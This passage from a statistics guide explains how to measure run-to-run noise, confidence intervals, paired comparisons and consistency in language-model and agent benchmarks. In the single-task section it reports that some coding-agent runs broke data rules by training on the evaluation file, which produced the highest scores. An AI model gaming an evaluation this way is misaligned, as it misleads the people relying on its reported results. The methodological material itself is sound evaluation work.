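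The formula treats σ as known. For a 10-point difference, Bjarnason and colleagues' table lists one run of each model as enough at most noise levels, but σ can't be estimated from one run, so the evaluator would have to take it from earlier work. The formula also assumes that run scores are roughly bell-shaped. Their data passed a test of this in 11 of 12 settings, although ten runs would reveal only large departures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the assumption can fail when an agent tends to either succeed completely or fail early. It also advises against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because a difference that is large by chance makes the experiment look powerful. The evaluator should instead choose d in advance, as the smallest difference that would change a decision.

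All these run counts hold the items fixed, so they take no account of item noise (see "Confidence intervals and comparisons between two models").

### The spread on a single task

A company may care about a single task of its own, scored on a continuous scale. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each finished program by its AUC on a million flights the agents had not seen. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

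The median standard deviation between runs of the same agent and model was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Very little of this run-to-run variation came from measurement, since retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. When two agents were compared on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

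Those figures leave out 10 of the 312 runs, in which the agent broke the rules on using data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. Among the other runs, the mean and median of each pairing were close together, so the scores were not strongly skewed. The rule-breaking runs included the seven highest scores, and including these runs raises the best score from 0.7695 to 0.8293 and the median SD from 0.0107 to 0.0133. An SD over all the runs would have mixed ordinary variation with the effects of rule-breaking and described neither well. The best way to avoid this is to plot the individual scores and read the outputs behind the extreme ones. *The Resolution Hypothesis* also found distributions with several peaks, which arose because separate runs had produced scaffolds of different quality.

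With a single task, the only way to measure the spread is to repeat the task many times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent to confirm the largest differences they saw between agents on two of the models. They picked those differences after seeing the data, which probably makes the estimates too low. Someone who only wants a good program needs far fewer runs. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

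## Confidence intervals and comparisons between two models

The standard deviations in the previous section measure how much a score varies when a model answers the same items again. They don't include the variation that comes from the choice of items. A *95% confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a large enough test, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, where the *standard error* is the standard deviation of the estimate. Benchmark accuracy (on the existing items) and generalized accuracy (on new items like them) need different standard errors.

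In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) introduced most of the methods below to language model evaluation. The mathematics is much older, and Zhou and colleagues call it classical.

### Splitting the variance between items and runs

Miller treats the items in a test as a random sample from an endless supply. A single attempt then involves two pieces of luck: which item came up, and how the model happened to answer it. The *law of total variance* adds up their contributions:

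total variance = variance of the true per-item pass rates + mean variance within items

The variance of the pass rates is the item noise. The mean variance within items is the run noise, which came to 0.10 in the worked example. To find the item noise, start with the distance between each item's pass rate and the mean of 0.66:

| Per-item pass rate | Number of items | Squared distance from 0.66 | Total for these items |
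|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 0.1156 | 4.624 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.0196 | 0.392 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.0676 | 0.676 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.4356 | 8.712 |
| Total | 100 | | 14.44 |

Dividing 14.44 by 99 gives a variance of 0.146. This slightly overestimates the item noise, because each pass rate comes from only five runs and still contains a fifth of the run noise. Subtracting 0.10 ÷ 5 leaves 0.126. The total variance is therefore 0.126 + 0.10 = 0.226, and differences between items account for 56% of it.

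### Three standard errors from the same results

The 500 outputs give three different standard errors, depending on what the evaluator counts as one observation.

| Method | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all outputs as independent | √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 500) | 2.1 points | 61.8 to 70.2 | Neither purpose |
| Treat the item as the unit | √(0.146 ÷ 100) | 3.8 points | 58.5 to 73.5 | Accuracy on new items like these |
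| Hold the items fixed | √(0.10 ÷ 500) | 1.4 points | 63.2 to 68.8 | Accuracy on these 100 items |

The 2.1 is wrong both for new items and for these 100 items. For new items, the interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.8. Five attempts at the same item tend to have the same result, so 500 outputs contain less information about new items than one output from each of 500 items would. For these 100 items, the interval is too wide by a factor of 1.5, because it treats fixed differences in difficulty between items as random variation. Zhou and colleagues found that, on their coding problems, the pooled interval was typically about half the right width for new problems and twice the right width for the fixed set.

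The standard error of 3.8 can be calculated without special software. The evaluator averages the runs for each item, takes the standard deviation of the 100 averages, and divides it by √100. Run noise needs no separate term because it already adds to the spread of these averages. The standard error of 1.4 is the standard deviation across the five runs, 3.2, divided by √5.

Both valid figures can be worth publishing if the report labels them. Keller and colleagues found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

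### What extra runs buy

More runs reduce the run noise but leave the item noise as it was:

standard error for new items = √((item noise + run noise ÷ runs) ÷ items)

| Runs | Standard error for new items | Standard error for these items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 0 |

The standard error for one run differs slightly from the 4.7 that the coin-toss formula gave earlier because the calculation here divides by 99 instead of 100. Most of the reduction in standard error comes from the first few runs, and no number of runs brings it below about 3.5. A 200-item test run once would have a standard error of 3.4, so doubling the number of items reduces the standard error more than any number of repeated runs.

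How much repeated runs help depends on the mix of items. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for their median model and by 23% at most. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) found a wider range of reductions using 50 answers per item from four small or mid-sized open models. For Llama 3.1 70B on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the standard error was 0.40 points, compared with 0.44 for a single deterministic run. For Ministral 8B on the reasoning test MuSR, it was 0.91 points, compared with 1.82. These models had close to a 50% chance of answering many MuSR items correctly, so averaging removed a lot of noise.

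Their formula for the standard error uses the raw variance of the pass rates, without subtracting the run noise that remains in them. This hardly matters with 50 answers per item, but with the five runs of the worked example, the formula would count some run noise twice and give 4.0 points instead of 3.8.

New items usually cost more than new runs, because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

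best number of runs = √((run noise ÷ item noise) × (cost of an item ÷ cost of an attempt))

In the worked example, five runs would be best if a new item cost about 31 times as much as one attempt. The exact number of runs matters little, because precision changes slowly near the optimum. Zhou and colleagues argue that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark was to make it possible to measure the two kinds of noise, which takes only two or three runs.

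Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. Miller considers a true/false test where the model answers in one token. At temperature 0, the model always passes an item it would otherwise pass 60% of the time, and always fails one it would otherwise pass 40% of the time. If the same thing happened in the worked example, the model would pass the same 70 items on every run. This would remove the run noise, but the score would move from 66 to 70, and the standard error for new items would be 4.6 points, up from 3.8 with five ordinary runs. Zhang and colleagues saw a shift of similar size in the other direction on MuSR, where Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.0% at temperature 0.7 but scored 24.8% when it always took the most probable token.

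For tests with one-token answers, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the item's score. This removes the noise between runs without any reruns, but it doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

### Items that belong together

The calculations so far assume that the items are independent of one another. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably fail most of them. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this. For each cluster of related items, the evaluator adds up the distances from the mean, keeping their plus and minus signs, and squares the sum:

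clustered standard error = √(total of the squared sums) ÷ number of items

If the 100 items in the worked example were 50 pairs with matching pass rates, the standard error would rise from 3.8 to 5.4 points, about what a test of 50 independent items would give. If the pass rates within pairs were uncorrelated, it would stay near 3.8. The formula also covers repeated runs, and gives 3.8 again when the 500 outputs are grouped into clusters of five, one cluster per item.

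Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of items.

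Clusters are not always obvious. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive LLM judges are to the wording of their prompts, first inferred clusters from item names and found none in two of its four tasks. But a field in the data set showed that items in both tasks shared source documents, so the first "clustered" intervals for those tasks were ordinary item-level intervals. Resampling whole documents did not change any of the paper's conclusions.

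### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model attempts the same 100 items five times and averages 73%, with a standard error of 4.03 points. If the two models had attempted different items, the variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(3.82² + 4.03²), or 5.6 points. The interval for the 7-point lead would be −3.9 to 17.9, which includes zero.

Both models attempted the same items, though, so an unusually easy set would have helped both. A *paired comparison* removes this shared effect by first subtracting one model's pass rate from the other's on each item.

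| Change in pass rate from first model to second | Number of items |
|---|---|
| +60 points | 5 |
| +40 points | 10 |
| +20 points | 20 |
| 0 | 55 |
| −40 points | 10 |

The changes still average +7 points, and their standard deviation is 23.2. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 2.3, which narrows the interval to between 2.5 and 11.5 points. The same data now give good evidence that the second model is better on items like these.

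In general, the saving depends on the *covariance*, which measures how far the two models tend to do well on the same items:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

In practice most models score poorly on similar items, so pairing their scores by item reduces the variance of the estimated difference. Miller calls this reduction "free". If the two models' scores were unrelated across items, their covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the variance.

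Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that passes half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 164), or 3.9 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5.5 points, so it must exceed 1.96 × 5.5, or about 11 points, to be significant. The table lists Wang's rounded figures for the other methods alongside those for the worked example.

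| Method | Worked example: standard error | Worked example: smallest significant difference | HumanEval: standard error | HumanEval: smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6.5 | 12.8 | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, runs averaged | 5.6 | 10.9 | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, runs averaged | 2.3 | 4.5 | 1–2 | 2–4 |

(The worked example averages five runs. Wang's figures assume enough answers to remove most of the run noise.)

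In the worked example, the figure for one paired run comes from splitting the variance of the changes, 0.0536, into run noise and item noise. The run noise is 0.10 for the first model and 0.045 for the second, for a sum of 0.145. Averaging over five runs reduces this sum to a fifth, 0.029, so the remaining 0.0246 is item noise in the difference. With one run, the variance would be 0.0246 + 0.145, or 0.170, which gives 4.1 points.

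Subtracting the leftover run noise is essential here because the item noise in a difference is often very small. Wang tested the estimate on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, its typical error was 70%, even after he enlarged the sample to 2,000 problems by resampling.

A true difference equal to the smallest significant one would reach significance only about half the time. For the usual 80% power, the multiplier is 2.80, as in the earlier calculation for fixed items. Miller's version includes item noise:

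items needed = 2.80² × variance of the difference ÷ d²

Detecting a 3-point difference between the two example models would take about 1,480 items with one run of each model, 470 with five runs, and 215 with unlimited runs. Miller's example, with no run noise but more item noise, needs 969 items. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 items, but few agent tests have close to that many.

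### What Wang found across many pairs of models

Wang applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. He found that the total noise in a single-run comparison is easy to predict. For two models of similar accuracy, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to the coin-toss standard error of one model:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ items)

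Readers can therefore check a published comparison without the results for each item. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two agents that each solve about half the tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a lead of less than 4.4 points in a single run of each is not significant. The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance. It also failed for two entries from the SWE-Fixer system. Wang attributes this to their use of a deterministic filter instead of a fresh answer from the model.

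Wang also found that run noise is usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half that from run noise. On SWE-bench Verified, where he compared two versions of a model during training, it was about a sixth of that from run noise. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter.

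Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. The noise in one model's score is mostly item noise, and most of that cancels when two similar models attempt the same items. In the worked example, item noise makes up 56% of the variance of a single attempt but only about 15% of the variance of the paired difference. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition gains little, but they measured the noise in one model's score, so their finding doesn't contradict this one.

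Run noise does not always dominate. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that it dominated at temperature 0.8 but item noise dominated at 0.2. Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, compared small models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, at temperature 0. On maths questions, item noise made up 89% of the variance of the difference between the two prompts' scores for Gemma 3 12B, and 2% for Qwen 3 8B. The instruction raised Gemma's score by 42 points, and its effect on a given question was much the same on every run, so repeated runs could do little to reduce the variance. For Qwen, the two prompts were nearly equivalent, and most of the differences were run noise. An evaluator should therefore run a pilot to measure how much of the variance comes from each source before committing to many runs. Wang's data come only from tests with right and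 wrong answers, and he did not adjust for clusters.

### Intervals that leave out item noise

Some published intervals include only the variation between runs. Wang calls the intervals for Terminal-Bench incorrect for this reason. He gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. An interval based only on variation between runs would have zero width, so the second model would appear certain to be better. But with a different set of 100 questions, each score could easily move by 5 points.

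Such an interval is valid for benchmark accuracy, but calling it "incorrect" is fair if readers take it as evidence about other tasks, as most probably will. In the worked example, the two possible intervals are ±7.5 points and ±2.8 points, so an unlabeled interval could mislead readers badly.

Wang also considers whether very small agent tests are defensible because their tasks are too hard to pass by luck. He accepts that solving one open problem would be impressive on its own. But models would fail almost every problem in a test made up of such problems, and once a model starts passing some of them, the usual statistics apply again.

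He criticises the report on Meta's Llama 3 models for the opposite problem. Its intervals for HumanEval extend about 7 points either side of each score, and comparing them ignores the fact that the models attempted the same problems. By that method, two models' scores would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be detectable. Pairing the results by problem would have made much smaller differences detectable from the same answers.

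Neither kind of interval accounts for errors in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by hand-checking 18 items on which Llama 3.1 70B was nearly always wrong but gave fairly consistent answers. They found that 8 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

### Small tests and scores near 0 or 100%

The multiplier 1.96 relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this theorem can be unreliable when there are few results. If a model passes all 20 items of a test, the coin-toss formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%.

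Less extreme scores can have the same problem in a milder form. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. They decline to name a test size at which the normal interval becomes safe, because that size depends on the circumstances.

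They recommend two replacements, both available in standard software. The *Wilson interval* is a modified formula for proportions. The *Bayesian interval* is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, assuming that every accuracy was equally likely before the results were seen. After p passes and f failures, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + p, 1 + f) distribution. For 20 passes out of 20, both intervals start at 83.9%. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76.4% to 99.1%.

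These formulas take one result per item, so entering 330 passes out of 500 runs would repeat the pooling mistake. Bowyer and colleagues give a Bayesian method for questions grouped by passage. It assumes that each passage has its own pass rate, which varies around an overall accuracy. Repeated runs are grouped by item in the same way, so the method can be used with items in place of passages. In their simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method with the right coverage at every test size. The simulated data followed the method's own assumptions, which gave it an advantage. When they varied those assumptions, their Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation.

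### Resampling the items

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. For a test with 100 items and five runs of each, the computer draws 100 items at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all five runs of each item it draws. It calculates the score, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two models, it keeps both models' runs for each item it draws and calculates the difference between their scores.

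The engineers at Indeed tested this method against plausible alternatives. They simulated a model with a true accuracy of 70% on 200 items with five runs each, and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true accuracy.

| What the bootstrap draws | Contained the true accuracy | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Items, with all five runs of each | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Items, then runs within each item | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
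| Items, with one random run of each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Items, after a majority vote over the runs | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling runs as well as items counts the run noise twice, because that noise already affects the item averages. In the worked example, it would give a standard error of 4.0 points instead of 3.8. The majority vote fails because it measures the accuracy of the vote rather than of a single answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on every two-choice question, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time. That figure would suit only a product that takes a vote.

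A formula based on the item averages did as well as the best bootstrap, with 94.7% coverage and intervals of almost the same width. These results support Miller's view that bootstrapping is unnecessary for simple averages. Bootstrapping is more useful for statistics with no convenient formula, such as a median cost.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small tests, whereas Indeed's were accurate even with 100 items. Two differences between the simulations probably explain this. First, Indeed simulated a single accuracy of 70%, far from the extremes, where a bootstrap fails worst. If a model passes all 20 items, for example, every resample also contains 20 passes, so the interval has zero width. Second, Indeed's simulated model was close to the coin-flip model. Only 2.5% of the variance was due to items, so 100 items with five runs each gave about as much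 information as nearly 500 independent results. For the worked example, with 66% on 100 items, a normal interval and a bootstrap should both be adequate.

### Models of item difficulty, and overdispersion

Keller and colleagues recommend a *mixed model*, a more ambitious approach that estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In their data, it produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. A guide from Tidyverse, a family of packages for the programming language R, shows the code for three LLMs that answered 25 programming questions three times each. Using all three runs cut the standard errors by about a quarter compared with one run, but the differences between the LLMs were still not significant. The guide's model gives each question a single difficulty for all three LLMs. If different questions are hard for different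 LLMs, its standard errors are too small for conclusions about new questions.

The same weakness can show up as *overdispersion*, meaning results vary more than a statistical model predicts. If a mixed model estimates that an LLM has a 60% chance of passing an item, the number of passes in five independent runs should have a variance of 5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 1.2. In real data, five passes out of five and none out of five are often more common than the model predicts. The worked example shows the same pattern relative to the coin-flip model, which assumes every item has the same chance of being passed.

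*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026 workshop) handles this by adding one parameter, κ (kappa), which lets the chance of a pass vary around the predicted value. This multiplies the variance of the number of passes by (κ + number of runs) ÷ (κ + 1), so with five runs and κ = 1, the variance triples. The change greatly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty (see "Whether the ranking of models holds up" for what this means with many models).

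*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can rediscover known security flaws, found the same pattern with ten LLMs and four runs each. Allowing for overdispersion improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 155, about seven times its standard error. A small κ means that runs on the same item agree more than the predicted chance would suggest, although the paper mistakenly says the opposite. Both papers come from the security company AISLE, so a replication by another group would be useful.

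Overdispersion can have several causes, and neither paper separates them. An LLM may be unusually good at a particular item, perhaps because it knows the software library involved, and giving the item a single difficulty for all LLMs can't capture that. Runs may share a cached reply, or a server fault may make many items fail in the same run.

The item-based standard error of 3.8 accounts for the first two causes because it uses the actual spread of the item averages and doesn't assume that runs of the same item are independent. The fixed-item standard error of 1.4 accounts for an LLM's particular strengths but would be too small if some replies came from a cache. A fault that affects many items at once can make both standard errors too small. The Q statistic from the previous section can reveal such a fault if it affected some runs more than others.

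## Agreement between runs on each item

A histogram of the per-item pass rates is the simplest way to show whether a model gives the same result each time it attempts the same item. Standard errors describe only the uncertainty in the model's overall score.

With five runs, an item can have one of six pass rates, so the histogram has six bars. In the worked example, the bars from 0% to 100% hold 20, 0, 10, 10, 20 and 40 items. The steady model would have bars only at the two ends, and the coin-flip model would have a hump around 66%. A report can print the six counts in one line, which lets readers calculate pass/fail agreement and the per-item standard deviation. Readers need the full grid to see which items were unstable or whether several items failed in the same run.

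A histogram of item pass rates from only a few runs can put items in the wrong bar. If an item's true pass rate is 80%, five runs will put it in the 80% bar only 41% of the time and in the 100% bar 33% of the time. The standard error of a single item's pass rate can be as high as 22 percentage points with five runs, and 6 points even with 64.

### Pairwise agreement, unanimity and intraclass correlation

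*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two randomly chosen runs give the same result on a randomly chosen item. Five runs form ten pairs. If the model passed an item four times and failed it once, the six pairs of passes agree and the four pairs that include the failure don't.

| Runs passed, out of 5 | Number of items | Pairs that agree, out of 10 | Total for these items |
|---|---|---|---|
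| 5 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | | 800 |

The 100 items have 1,000 pairs between them, so pairwise agreement is 80%. There is also a shortcut. Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), which is twice the item's variance, so:

pairwise agreement = 1 − 2 × mean per-item variance = 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80

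*Unanimity* is the share of items with the same result on every run. The model passed 40 items every time and failed 20 every time, so unanimity is 60%.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the standard name for a figure from the previous section, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

ICC = item noise ÷ (item noise + run noise) = 0.126 ÷ 0.226 = 0.56

Medical researchers and psychologists use the ICC to check whether a measurement can distinguish between patients despite varying from one occasion to the next. In an evaluation, the items take the place of the patients. A high ICC means that the results of one run predict well which items the model will pass in another.

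| Model | Pairwise agreement | Unanimity over 5 runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 60% | 0.56 |
| Steady model | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Coin-flip model (expected) | 55% | 13% | 0 |

Unanimity falls as the evaluator adds runs, because another run can turn a unanimous item into a mixed one but not the reverse. The next table shows this for the five runs of the worked example, giving the average unanimity over every choice of two, three or four runs.

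| Runs used | Unanimity | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 64% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

As the number of runs grows, unanimity falls toward the share of items that the model is certain to pass or certain to fail, which could be very small. Pairwise agreement compares two runs at a time, so extra runs make the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. A report that gives unanimity should also state the number of runs. To compare a five-run study with a three-run study, an evaluator can use pairwise agreement, or average unanimity over every set of three runs from the five-run study.

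### Identical text, identical answers and identical results

Two runs can agree on an item in their exact text, their final answer, or their score. If one run answers B and the other answers C, and both are wrong, they agree only in score. If the software extracts and scores answers consistently, the agreement rate is at least as high for answers as for text, and at least as high for scores as for answers.

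Atil and colleagues measured the first two levels in 2024. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, eight multiple-choice tasks drawn at random from two popular benchmarks. They ran each model ten times per task at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Their "total agreement rate" is the share of questions on which all ten runs agree, calculated separately for the raw text and the extracted answer.

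On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer on all ten runs for 50% of the questions, and the same text for none. The paper also reports how many questions the model got right on every run and on at least one run, which is enough to work out the rest:

| GPT-4o on 100 college maths questions | With solved examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Right on every run | 44 | 41 |
| Same wrong answer on every run | 6 | 9 |
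| Wrong on every run, but with different answers | 6 | 6 |
| Right on some runs and wrong on others | 44 | 44 |

All runs therefore gave the same text on 0% of items, the same answer on 50% and the same result on 56%, with or without the examples. Outputs were much more stable on other tasks. On a navigation task with two options, when the prompt included examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in every run on 99.6% of questions and the same text on 46%.

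Identical texts should contain identical answers, so agreement on answers should be at least as high as agreement on text. Readers can use this to check published figures. For GPT-3.5 on a wordplay task without examples, the paper lists 97.2% agreement on text but 95.6% on answers, so either the software that extracted the answers was inconsistent or one of the numbers is wrong.

Atil and colleagues also found that agreement was lower when outputs were longer, and suggested limiting output length to make models more stable. Their models answered without reasoning at length, but a tight limit on a current reasoning model could cut off the reasoning that leads to the answer. When outputs are thousands of tokens long, text agreement will usually be close to zero, so it is mainly useful for detecting cached replies. Agreement on answers is more informative for multiple-choice and short-answer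 tests. For code or agent tasks, where many different outputs can be correct, agreement on results is often the only practical choice.

### Outcome consistency in agents

Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement on results with a score they call outcome consistency. For each item with pass rate p they calculate (2p − 1)², then average over the items. An item scores 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time. In the worked example:

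(40 × 1 + 20 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.04 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.68

This is too high, because a pass rate estimated from a few runs tends to look more extreme than the true one. An item with a true pass rate of one half should score 0. Five runs can't split evenly, though, so the best it can score is 0.04, and on average it will score 0.20. With pairwise agreement, which doesn't have this bias, the same quantity is:

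2 × pairwise agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60

Readers can correct a published figure without the results for each item:

corrected score = (runs × published score − 1) ÷ (runs − 1) = (5 × 0.68 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.60

Because every model in this study has five runs, the bias doesn't favour one model over another, but it would distort a comparison with a study that used ten runs.

Anyone reusing the formula should take it from the version published at ICML 2026. That version thanks four readers for spotting a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation but doesn't describe it. The formula in the February 2026 preprint is obviously wrong, because it divides each item's variance by p × (1 − p), which cancels out the pass rate. With five runs, every mixed item then scores −0.25 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1, whether the model passed it twice or four times. The worked example would score 0.50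 with that formula.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two agent tests. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. With so few tasks, one model's outcome consistency would have a standard error of about 0.08 if pass rates varied as much as in the worked example.

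Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both tests. Consistency was generally higher on tau-bench, where agents choose from a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where they search the open web. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs can differ in more ways.

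Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. An agent that fails every task in every run scores a perfect 1. They acknowledge this effect in the GAIA results, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. In most cases, consistency rose or fell steadily with difficulty, though one might expect it to be lowest on medium tasks, since agents nearly always pass easy tasks and fail hard ones.

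The study also compares how the agents worked, using one score for the mix of action types in two runs, such as searches and file edits, and another for the order of the actions. The mix was much more consistent than the order, which the paper summarises as "what but not when". Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because two runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, but not vice versa. The order can still matter in practice. In the paper's example, an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes after. If something interrupts the agent between the two steps, a customer who was charged first may have paid for an item that isn't in stock.

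### Why the ICC can collapse on an easy test

Suppose a model has a 98% chance of passing each item on a test. Two runs agree on an item if both pass or both fail, which happens 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). But the ICC is 0, because the items don't differ in difficulty and all the variance is run noise. If the model instead always passed 98 of 100 items and always failed the other two, agreement would rise only from 96% to 100%, but the ICC would rise from 0 to 1.

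The same thing happens to *chance-corrected* measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtract the agreement that luck alone would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the worked example, two unrelated runs that each passed 66% of items would agree on 55% of items by chance. The corrected value is (0.80 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.55, almost the same as the ICC. On the 98% test, chance agreement is 96%, the same as the observed agreement, so the corrected value is about zero.

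An ICC of 0 here correctly indicates that the failures in one run don't help to predict the failures in the next. But readers may wrongly take it to mean that the model is erratic, so any report of an ICC should include the pairwise agreement.

Other corrections estimate chance agreement differently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) sets the chance level from the format of the question, for example one half for a yes/no judgement. This gives 0.92 on the 98% test and 0.60 in the worked example, the same as the corrected outcome consistency. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated reports written by AI systems. Most ratings were "sound", so kappa understated how well the clinicians agreed, and the paper reports Gwet's AC1 instead. AC1 assumes less chance agreement when one category dominates, and would give 0.96 on the 98% test.

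The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed the ICC as a standard measure for agents. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each GAIA question, and did the same for eight model setups on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents. The last column below is calculated from their published variances and ICCs and does not appear in their paper.

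| Test and model | Accuracy | ICC | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 91% |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 81% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 87% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 82% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, two runs of GPT-5 agreed less often than two runs of GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 was far more consistent, because its ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its runs nearly always agreed and its scores hardly varied between questions. GPT-5 could answer some questions but not others, which raised the variance between questions and therefore the ICC. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the eight setups and the lowest ICC. It was less consistent than GPT-4o there, but its agreement was only about 5 points lower.

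The paper recommends trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. That seems a poor rule, because the ICC depends heavily on how much the items vary in difficulty. A paired comparison directly tests whether the improvement is real. Some of the measured inconsistency may have come from outside the models, since attempts that took more than two minutes counted as wrong and an unvalidated LLM judge did the scoring.

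Mustahsan and colleagues' ICC estimates are biased upward, like Rabanser and colleagues' score. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.648 with two attempts per question and 0.561 with 64. They explain that a few attempts exaggerate the differences between questions, and recommend 8 to 16 attempts on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones. But like Zhang and colleagues in the previous section, they don't subtract the leftover run noise. That omission alone would give about 0.64 with two attempts, so it explains nearly all of the gap. Subtracting the noise removes most of the bias without extra runs. The worked example gives 0.56 with the subtraction and would give 0.59 without it.

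### Agreement on the wrong answer

High agreement is reassuring only if the model is right. In the worked example, all runs agree on 60 items, but the model fails 20 of those every time.

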